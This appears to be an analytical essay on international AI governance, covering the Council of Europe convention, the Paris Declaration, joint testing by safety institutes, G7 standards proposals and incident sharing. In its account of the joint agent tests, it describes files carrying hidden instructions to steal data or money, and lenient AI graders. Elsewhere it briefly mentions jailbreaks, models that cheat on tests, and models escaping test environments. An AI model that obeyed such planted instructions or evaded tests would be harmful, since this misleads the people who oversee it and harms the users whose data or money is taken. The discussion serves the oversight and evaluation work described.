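The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In December 2021 one of its committees adopted a paper on the possible elements of an AI treaty, and the member governments then told a successor committee to write one. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiation, as did 68 observers from civil society and industry. The governments adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

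The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, 20 months after it opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October, the Dutch government's treaty registry listed 21 signatories and no ratification other than the EU's (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

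The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from states that are. No EU country has signed separately, so unless more countries sign, those three must come from the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If the fifth ratification arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, more than five years after the committee's paper.

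The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature requires each party to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party must have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, including testing systems before first use "where appropriate". It must ensure that people can get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or strongly influenced. It must also appoint an independent body to oversee compliance, report to the other parties within two years of joining, and consider whether to ban certain uses. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the convention sets no penalty for a breach.

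The convention's exemptions exclude much of what matters for frontier AI. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and national defence is outside the treaty. The security clause rests on the assumption that such activities will comply with international law, but states already had to comply with that law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) is therefore only slightly too strong in calling the clause a blanket exemption.

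Private companies, which build nearly all frontier models, are only partly exempt. Each party must address the risks from their activities, but it can either apply the convention's obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU ratify the convention. The EU and Norway have chosen the obligations, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Opinio Juris argues that this lack of clarity endangers the aim of the whole treaty. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's treatment of public authorities and companies to the setting in which states negotiated it. The Council of Europe was built to protect people from their own governments, so it is perhaps an unusual place to write rules for AI developers.

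The convention's worst gap for frontier safety is probably its research exemption. It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Someone could steal a dangerous model, or the model could act against its developer's wishes, long before its release. A lawyer might argue that the convention still covers training such a model, but a safeguard that depends on winning that argument is weak. The parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about important risks that come up in research.

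### The Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security cites their statement, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The Declaration came 49 days after the Call, at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. It has fewer signatories than the Call and creates no binding duties.

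The fullest list of signatories is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day. The nine governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Together they make three commitments:

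- They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and create a public repository.
- They accept responsibility according to their role, and promise to comply with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, support independent evaluation, and build in ways to shut models down. Governments recognise that laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.
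- They will share information, report incidents and develop early warning systems. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The shutdown promise goes further than the convention by covering training and internal use, a stage that the convention's research exemption mostly leaves out. The companies also made this promise themselves, and they cannot be parties to the convention.

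Most of the other wording is loose, and none of the three commitments has a deadline. Developers will support independent evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already works with outside evaluators may not have to do anything new. On serious incidents, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", so they had not yet agreed that they needed a mechanism or what it would do.

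*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. No Chinese developer signed either. The nine signatory governments together hold at most 10% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers, so the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft probably matter more. But these companies are American, so their promise to follow standards set by national authorities depends largely on the US government, which did not sign.

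CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak to be effective, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, but a text with shared limits would very likely have taken longer than seven weeks.

The declaration's loose form also shows in the differences between its copies. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. It omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer missing from the Dutch list. The Canadian copy also names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the Dutch copy and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification. This difference may only be left over from an earlier draft, but verification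 is one of the most disputed subjects in arms control, and the copies do not show whether Canada agreed to include it.

The convention has a single original in the Council of Europe's archives, and correcting its French version took a formal decision by the member governments in April 2025. This formality takes time. A country that did not help negotiate the convention can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party agrees, whereas the declaration could add three governments within a day.

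### Do thin duties explain the pace?

Countries signed the treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, about a year after China proposed the organization in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That is less than half the time the Council of Europe took to write its convention, so treaties are not always slow to negotiate. This comparison does not yet cover the time between agreeing on a text and bringing it into effect.

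One explanation is that states agree quickly when an agreement requires little of them. China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance, and states can found a body for that purpose while leaving the difficult rules for later. The Paris Declaration and the still undefined US-China incident channel also fit this explanation.

The convention took 29 months to negotiate, even though its duties are about as undemanding as treaty duties get. According to its explanatory report, no provision is meant to create new human rights obligations. The recurring phrase "adopt or maintain" lets a party meet many of its duties with laws it already has, and even non-binding guidance can count as a measure.

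Leadership and membership seem to explain more. One government launched the World AI Cooperation Organization and another hosted the Paris meeting, and countries that disliked either project stayed away. The Council of Europe had to find wording that its own members, the EU and the United States could all accept, so the two faster texts avoided the disagreements that slowed it down. The US-China channel is the exception, because both main rivals took part, and how little they committed to probably did matter.

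None of the five arrangements combines a quick agreement with demanding duties. Five cases are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that undemanding duties make a quick agreement easier but don't guarantee one.

Undemanding treaty terms may even delay ratification. A government whose laws already satisfy a treaty gains little by ratifying it, and can easily let more urgent business in parliament go first. This would help explain why a convention that requires so little had one ratification after two years. If a treaty on frontier safety offered ratifying states an exclusive benefit from the date they ratified, governments would have a reason to ratify quickly.

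### Changing the rules as fast as the models change

The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the task capacity of AI agents, roughly how long a job they can finish unaided, doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 18 to 150 in the 29 months it took to write the convention, so a rule that was sensible when negotiations began could easily be useless by the end.

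Rules about computing power become outdated particularly fast, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties that would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The proposed thresholds run from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousand-fold range. One proposal has the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold, while other researchers argue for revising it as often as every couple of months.

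The Council of Europe convention could not keep up with either schedule. An amendment needs the approval of the organisation's member governments and takes effect 30 days after every party has accepted it. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of accepting an amendment within two years, independently of the others. The chance that all accept in time is 59% with five parties and 11% with 21, so each country that joins makes the treaty harder to update.

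The drafters responded by writing in general terms. They covered the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement, and chose an abstract definition so that the text would remain valid as the technology changed. The preamble also allows for further agreements on specific issues. General terms work for principles, which don't go out of date quickly, but a developer can't determine from a general principle which test to run.

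Older treaties stay current by putting states' duties in the main text, which rarely changes and needs full ratification, and the lists, limits and methods in a technical annex, which the parties can change by a quicker procedure. Many treaties combine this with tacit consent, where a change takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. A government that does nothing counts as agreeing, so its inaction doesn't delay the others.

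| Treaty | What can change | How a change passes | Shortest usual wait | Growth in agents' task capacity over that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Any clause | Every party accepts it | No upper limit, then 30 days | No upper limit |
| Safety of Life at Sea Convention | Technical annex | Too few states object: it fails if over a third of the parties do, or states with half the world's merchant tonnage | About 18 months | 6 to 23 times |
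| Chemical Weapons Convention | Lists of chemicals | No party objects within 90 days; otherwise the parties' conference decides | About 9 months | 2.4 to 4.8 times |
| Montreal Protocol | Limits on substances already covered | The parties decide, by vote if necessary, and the result binds all of them | 6 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |

The shipping treaty used to have a rule more like the Council of Europe's. Its 1960 version required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it took effect. This was so slow that governments adopted a new treaty with tacit consent in 1974.

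These waits cover only the legal steps. Someone also has to notice the problem, propose a change and win support for it. After the attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took until November 2019 to agree to add that class of chemicals to the convention's lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. The process took 27 months, even though the parties used one of the faster procedures and the attack had already shown that the danger was real.

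An AI treaty would therefore need an even faster way to update its most technical parts. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act, an executive order of President Biden's and a vetoed California bill each tasked an office with revising a computing threshold. A treaty could similarly let a technical committee change a threshold or a list of tests within limits the parties had set, and the parties could overrule it afterwards. Governments would have to trust the committee, and those with leading developers would want to control it.

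Designers should also choose carefully whose objections count. If an AI treaty copied the shipping rule but used computing power instead of tonnage, the United States, with its 75% share, could block any change alone. If it counted only the number of objecting parties, states with no frontier developers could impose rules on those that have them. Requiring objections from several states, including at least one with a frontier developer, to block a change might work as a compromise, though the US might refuse to join without a veto.

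Clubs have none of these procedures, so they can revise a text whenever they meet, but somebody has to call the meeting and every member has to agree again. The Paris Declaration calls for standards and tests that keep pace with the models, but it does not specify when its own commitments would be revised or who would propose a change.

### When a government changes its mind

A club text is easy to abandon because there is nothing to withdraw from. A new government can stop sending officials or mentioning the commitment without announcing a decision. The first US-China talks on AI lapsed in much this way after the US administration changed in early 2025. The Paris Declaration will face a similar test when Macron, its host, leaves office in May 2027, six months after the signing.

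The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known case of a club agreement that collapsed almost as quickly as governments had made it. It was a political commitment rather than a treaty, although the UN Security Council endorsed it. Negotiators took about 20 months to move from an interim deal to the final one, and President Trump withdrew the United States less than 16 months after he first took office.

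Clubs don't always collapse, however. The Network survived the same change of US administration in 2025, though under a new name, and the United States remained a member. Its technical work of comparing test methods is useful to a government whatever that government thinks of AI regulation, and this may have protected the Network better than a strongly worded declaration would have.

A treaty may not be much harder to leave than an informal club. A party to the Council of Europe convention can give notice at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect three to four months later. It can also weaken its commitment without leaving, because the convention lets each party change its declaration on private companies at any time.

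Negotiators can choose a longer notice period, though, and it can outlast a government. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, no party could give notice of withdrawal in the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. President Trump announced the US withdrawal in June 2017, but it did not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election, and President Biden rejoined within months. When Trump withdrew again in January 2025, the three-year restriction had long expired, and the United States was out a year later.

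Treaties are most vulnerable to a change of government between signature and ratification. The United States signed the convention on the day it opened in September 2024, but a new president took office four and a half months later, and the country has still not ratified it. In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. Slow ratification leaves time for voters to elect a government that abandons the agreement before it binds anyone.

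National law may protect an agreement better than a club or a treaty does. The EU will carry out its obligations towards companies under the convention mainly through its AI Act, which would stay in force if the EU left the convention. A club can get the same protection if its members write the agreed rule into their own laws. A government that wanted to drop the rule would then usually have to win a vote in parliament.

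A long notice period may also keep some governments from joining, since those that cannot predict what AI will be able to do in two years will hesitate to bind themselves for four. A treaty could reduce that worry by letting a party suspend a particular test or threshold at short notice, provided it published its reasons and its other duties stayed in force.

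## Agreeing on common tests and standards

Most safety promises depend on a test. A government that promises to keep dangerous models off its market has to find out which models are dangerous, and other governments have to trust its finding or repeat the work. Agreeing on a test is a common-method problem, so it should be one of the easiest parts of AI safety to coordinate. The Network has worked on it since 2024 and has made real but slow progress.

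### The Network's joint tests

Governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the Network's first meeting, which ten members held in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. The same ten are members today, and they have published three joint tests.

| Date | Led by | Models | Languages | What they tested |
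|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the tests | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Safeguards on privacy, crime and copyright; hacking skills |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Unnamed | 9 | Agents' handling of fraud and private data; hacking skills |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, but Singapore measured a score of 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams compared their code and transcripts and found that their software read the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.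 The members knew the problems were too easy for the model and used them mainly to practise working together.

The reading test also produced a gap, this time because the institutes prompted the model differently rather than because of a mistake. The US institute had the model reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and measured 82.7 out of 100. The UK institute gave it only basic instructions and measured 73.3, while Singapore's added four worked examples and measured 77.5. A safety rule for models scoring above 80 would have covered this model under the US result but not under the UK or Singapore results. Evaluators call the effort to bring out what a model can do "elicitation", and institutes that put in different amounts of it are in effect running different tests.

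The second exercise tested AI models in different languages. Members produced 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the grades. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the checkers found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Even within one language, reviewers could disagree about whether an answer was safe.

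The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. It was published at a meeting in Vancouver, as the European Commission reported in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues report that one model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. These rates are hard to interpret because an agent could fail by behaving unsafely, refusing a harmless task or being unable to use the tools. Each model also attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each, so a measured rate of 40% in one language has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

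Translating the tools could make them fail, because a translator might change a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up. The AI graders were also unreliable. One disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, usually because the AI was more lenient. In one case, the graders classed moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, in the hacking tests, one model became less accurate as testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Any fixed setting would have favoured one of them. The members' common standard may therefore have to specify how an evaluator chooses the settings for each model, instead of prescribing one set for all models.

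The later exercises went more smoothly than the first, partly because Singapore's institute ran the language tests for everyone in February and the fraud and privacy tests in July. The other members mostly translated and graded. This division of work was sensible, but it means the exercises provide little evidence that ten institutes working separately would now get the same result. The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise.

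### From joint tests to written guidance

Members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. They adopted the Network's current name, and the UK became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these points, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check the transcripts for faults, and state how uncertain the results are. Few scientists would dispute this advice, but it is useful because the United States, the EU and eight other governments previously had no shared list to hold evaluators to.

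The Network's full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed in July at a meeting in Seoul. It is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. The guide covers the basics of testing, but little of what a government worried about biological weapons or loss of control would want.

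The Network's choice to start there is reasonable, since new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. But the guide came 20 months after the founding meeting. At the growth rate the UN panel estimates, the task capacity of agents grew by a factor of 7 to 32 in that period. The members have made agents their next priority.

### What makes a result reusable

An institute needs more than the score if it wants to rely on another institute's result instead of repeating the test. The table lists the guide's requirements, with reasons taken from the guide and the joint exercises.

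| What the report must contain | Why another institute needs it |
|---|---|
| The ability the test is supposed to measure | Exam questions may be a poor guide to practical skill |
| The exact model version and the company hosting it | Hosts can run the same model with different capabilities |
| The versions of the test and its code | A later score may differ only because the questions changed |
| Prompts, reasoning effort, number of attempts and other settings | Different prompting alone put the US and UK reading scores more than nine points apart |
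| Whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them | A refusal can look like an inability |
| The grading method, with a check against human graders | AI graders are often too lenient |
| The number of questions and runs, with a margin of error | A small difference may be chance |
| Full logs from the model and the grader | Someone else can find a mistake like the one in Singapore's first score |
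| Any sign that the model cheated or noticed the test | It may behave differently in ordinary use |

The guide also lets evaluators adjust their prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions, but asks them to report the score on the rest, which they must not look at beforehand. Otherwise an evaluator could tailor the prompts to the scored questions, and the score would exaggerate the model's ability.

The February paper listed five open questions, and in July three members published their own answers to three of them. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, France about what to test first when money and time are short, and Canada about what to publish. The AI Security Institute summarised these answers, but each is the view of a single institute, and the Network has not adopted them. Members still disagree about how closely to follow a shared report template and whether every test should start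 from a specific account of how harm could occur.

Canada's question is the hardest one for governments that want to reuse each other's test results. Its institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold data on weapons and hacking and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Other governments would therefore find it hardest to check the results they most need from a published report.

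The Network has also not agreed on a maximum acceptable score. Two institutes could follow the guide, get the same score, and give their governments opposite advice about releasing the model. The omission may be wise for now, because a limit would turn a technical document into regulation, which the US government opposes.

### Why the Network dropped "safety"

The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until its San Diego meeting, and the new name leaves out "safety". One explanation is that the members have moved away from safety. Another is that they dropped the word to keep the United States in the Network.

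The US institute's account of its aims supports both. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the US government's standards agency. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its part in the Network is meant to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It mentioned the security of AI systems but not their safety.

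The order of events fits the second explanation. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) was already reporting doubts about the American and British positions in the week after the first meeting. The United States was not among the listed participants in the July 2025 exercise. Five months later it hosted the meeting that adopted the new name, and the Network's guide builds openly on a NIST draft. This does not prove that the United States made the name a condition. Britain had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, so the dislike of the word was not only American.

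The Network's work only partly supports the idea of a retreat. It was always mainly a measurement club. Under its old name, it tested models on school maths and warned in February 2025 against reading its results as a verdict on whether a model was safe. However, its most safety-relevant work, the agent exercise, came before the name change, and what it has published since is more general.

On balance, the name change seems a reasonable concession, because a network of AI institutes would have much less to offer its other members without the country that has most of the leading developers. The guidance on agents will better show how much the members have conceded. If it again leaves out safeguards and dangerous abilities, they will have given up substantive safety work as well as a word in the name. The stated aim of countering authoritarian influence may also hurt the network, since it makes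 it hard to bring in Chinese experts.

### The standards offer at Évian

Companies would also rather pass one common test than ten separate ones. On 17 June 2026, about a dozen technology executives had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, France. Five days earlier, the US government had put export controls on two Anthropic models because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards, and Anthropic had switched both off worldwide. The other governments there had therefore just seen how easily they could lose access.

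The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and analyze risks impartially. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared such a forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair, according to an OpenAI official in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). OpenAI also hoped the standards would help countries keep their access to the best models, which would make access an exclusive benefit of taking part.

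The leaders agreed to much less in writing. In the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI with supervisors and companies. They also asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information and identify good practice. The statement does not provide for a standards forum. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes the leaders as agreeing to "common standards" for assessing AI models, but the phrase comes from a separate G7 call about protecting children online.

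President Macron nevertheless told reporters that the G7 would create a platform on which democracies could define standards. Two efforts followed:

- On the government side, Canada's AI minister discussed a new international safety organisation with G7 counterparts in September, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the chair's statement listed a high-level expert group as an option, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.
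- The companies moved ahead separately. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three are planning a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

Four months after the lunch, then, the governments were still considering whether to form a group.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, objected to American leadership. In POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), he warned that "owning the standards and enforcing them" is how a company gains a permanent foothold abroad. Mistral competes with the American companies, so Mensch stands to gain from this argument, but it is a good one. A test designed around the abilities and paperwork of three large developers could easily be expensive for a small one. The Network's reliance on a NIST draft shows how readily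 American documents become the starting point.

When anyone can read and use a standard, though, control over it depends more on who can revise it, run the tests or refuse a certificate than on who first wrote it. A forum could start from an American text and still answer much of Mensch's objection if several members had to approve each revision and evaluators in any member country could run the tests.

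Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that governments should accept the offer on different terms. He wants government and civil society to help write the standards, and he wants the standards to be enforceable. He would also extend them beyond technical matters to how the companies treat customers and competitors, including access to computing power.

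Wheeler is right that companies shouldn't write the tests they have to pass. Extending the standards to competition seems unwise as a first step, because governments that could agree on a test for hacking skills may disagree for years about market access. He also doesn't say who would enforce the standards, and points instead to finance, where he thinks voluntary standards have been binding in practice.

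### How Basel standards become law

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a useful precedent for how a text with no legal force ends up in national law. Central bank governors set up the Committee in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets, so it had decades to build influence before the 2008 financial crisis. Wheeler mistakenly dates it to the aftermath of that crisis.

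The Committee's members agree on a standard by consensus and commit to applying it at home by a set date. National authorities then write it into their own rules. In the United States, the banking regulators can usually do this under powers Congress has already given them. In the EU, the Parliament and the member governments have to pass a law, and they can change the text before they pass it. Banks are legally bound only once these rules are in place, and their supervisors can then enforce them.

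The first Basel standard, in 1988, required a bank to hold capital worth at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary company loan of $100 million counted in full and needed $8 million of capital, while the same amount in home mortgages counted as half and needed $4 million. About a dozen countries wrote the standard, and more than 100 eventually adopted it. Outsiders had practical reasons to adopt it, because foreign supervisors and investors were more willing to trust a bank that met a familiar rule, and the International Monetary Fund and World Bank assess countries' supervision against principles that the Basel Committee wrote.

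Countries that formally adopt a standard may still weaken it in their national rules. Since 2012 the Committee has sent teams from other members to compare each member's rules with the agreed text, and it publishes the grades. In 2014 the EU received "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, while the United States received "largely compliant". The EU kept its main exceptions even after the grade made them public. When it adopted the last part of Basel III, the package written after the 2008 crisis, it retained special treatment for loans to small businesses and for some derivatives.

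Basel III has also been late. The Committee finished the package in December 2017 and set a start date of January 2022, which it moved to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of the final part from January 2025 and postponed the rules on trading risks more than once. The UK chose January 2027. US regulators did not publish a proposal until July 2023. After strong opposition from banks, a senior Federal Reserve official announced plans in September 2024 to cut the proposed increase in capital requirements for the largest banks by about half.

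A standard can also miss the firms that turn out to matter. Basel standards are meant for banks that operate internationally, and in 2019 the United States exempted many medium-sized banks from the full rule on holding easily sold assets. One of them was Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 when its customers withdrew their money. An AI standard that applied only to the largest developers could similarly miss smaller ones that turn out to matter.

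### What AI lacks by comparison

Basel worked as well as it did because members already had the means to apply it. Banks need a licence, so supervisors know which firms exist and can close those that break the rules. These supervisors also write the Basel standards. Most countries do not require a licence to train or release an AI model, and most AI safety institutes cannot force companies to hand over models, so they test unreleased ones only when the companies agree. The EU's AI Office is the main exception because it can require information from developers and fine them.

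The companies' plan for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers, has the same weakness. FINRA is private, but US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency approves its rules. A broker expelled from FINRA usually has to leave the business. Unless Congress passed a similar law for AI, a developer could leave its standards body and keep developing AI.

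AI also has no agreed measure of risk. Banking has the capital ratio, which is imperfect but which every supervisor calculates in roughly the same way. Even so, when the Committee had large banks assess the same imaginary portfolios in 2013, it found that differences in the banks' own methods could move a reported ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. It later limited how far a bank's own calculations could reduce its capital requirement. The Network had much the same problem in its first exercise. Regulators had used capital ratios for a quarter of a century by the time of the 2013 study, so disagreement between young AI institutes is a reason to wait before basing a legal limit on one score, but not to give up on measurement.

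The EU probably has the closest thing to the Basel route for AI. Its code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with binding duties under the AI Act. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, the code requires tests that others can reproduce and whose results hold up outside the test conditions. If the AI Office accepted the Network's non-binding guide as a way to meet that requirement, the guide would gain legal weight without a treaty.

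### Formal standards bodies

Governments could also leave the job to organisations that already write technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement that standard covers.

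| Body | Who decides | Does China take part? | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten governments' institutes, by agreement | No | 20 months from first meeting to first full guide |
| Basel Committee | Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, by consensus | Yes | About seven years from the first Basel III text to the last |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, by vote | Yes | Usually about three years per standard |
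| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies from 34 European countries, by vote | No | Requested in May 2023, due in April 2025 and missed |

Unlike the Network, ISO and IEC include both China and the United States, each with one vote. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can be certified under it without anyone testing its models for dangerous abilities. Large companies tend to be well represented on standards committees because they can afford to send staff to years of meetings, so moving the work to ISO and IEC would not remove Mensch's worry about ownership.

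The European standards show even more clearly how slow standard-setting can be. Their lateness was one of the Commission's main reasons for seeking to postpone the rules they were supposed to support, which cover high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. A small group of independent experts worked faster on the EU's code of practice for frontier models, even under a binding law. They wrote it in a little over nine months, with comments from about a thousand participants.

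It would make sense to divide the work by how quickly each body can move. The Network could revise tests and elicitation methods several times a year, while ISO and IEC could standardise what changes slowly, such as definitions, the contents of a test report and log formats. Chinese institutes could then produce results that others can interpret without joining the Network, whose largest member wants to counter their government's influence.

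### Signs of a failing standards club

A standards club can meet and publish regularly for years without changing how anyone tests a model. These signs are worth checking once a year:

- Institutes that test the same model separately still get different results, or have stopped trying. The Network's last published joint exercise is already more than a year old.
- Each new document leaves the hardest tests for the next one. Leaving agents out of the first guide was defensible, but leaving them out of the second would not be.
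- No government or company can name a decision that a shared test changed, such as a delayed release or a stronger safeguard.
- An important member remains on the list but stops doing the work, as the United States appeared to do in July 2025.
- Members adopt the standard with exceptions that protect their own companies, and keep the exceptions after others have pointed them out.
- Every leading model passes. The models may all be safe, but the test may also have become too easy or its questions may have leaked into the training data.
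- Developers choose which test conditions to report, and the club has no way to ask for the rest.

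## Sharing warnings, incidents and confidential findings

A shared test helps other governments and companies only if they learn the result, and developers have the strongest reasons to hide the most important results. A developer whose model breaks out of a test environment may need to warn rivals with the same weakness, a regulator, and the company whose computers the model has entered. Each needs different information, and some need it sooner than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between these flows of information, which people often confuse.

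| | Who tells whom | When | What makes people willing to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Companies, researchers and governments tell one another | All the time, usually before anything has gone wrong | Trust, and limits on what recipients may do with the information |
| Incident reporting | A developer tells a government authority | After a defined event, within a set period | Usually a legal duty, with confidentiality for the report |
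| Incident response | The developer's own teams, the victims, outside specialists and sometimes agencies tell one another | In real time | Contacts and plans made in advance |

The distinction matters most where one kind of sharing can discourage another. If telling peers about a near miss means a company must also report it to a regulator, the company will tell them about fewer near misses. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that vague definitions of an incident produce so many trivial reports that serious ones are overlooked, and that the office receiving reports may have nobody able to act on them. This advice is sound, although the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and they benefit from the narrow duties it prefers.

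### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's four founders wanted it, among other things, to give companies a secure way to exchange safety information. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) or tampering with its training data.
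- Threats are people trying to break into models or manipulate them, and the methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human direction.

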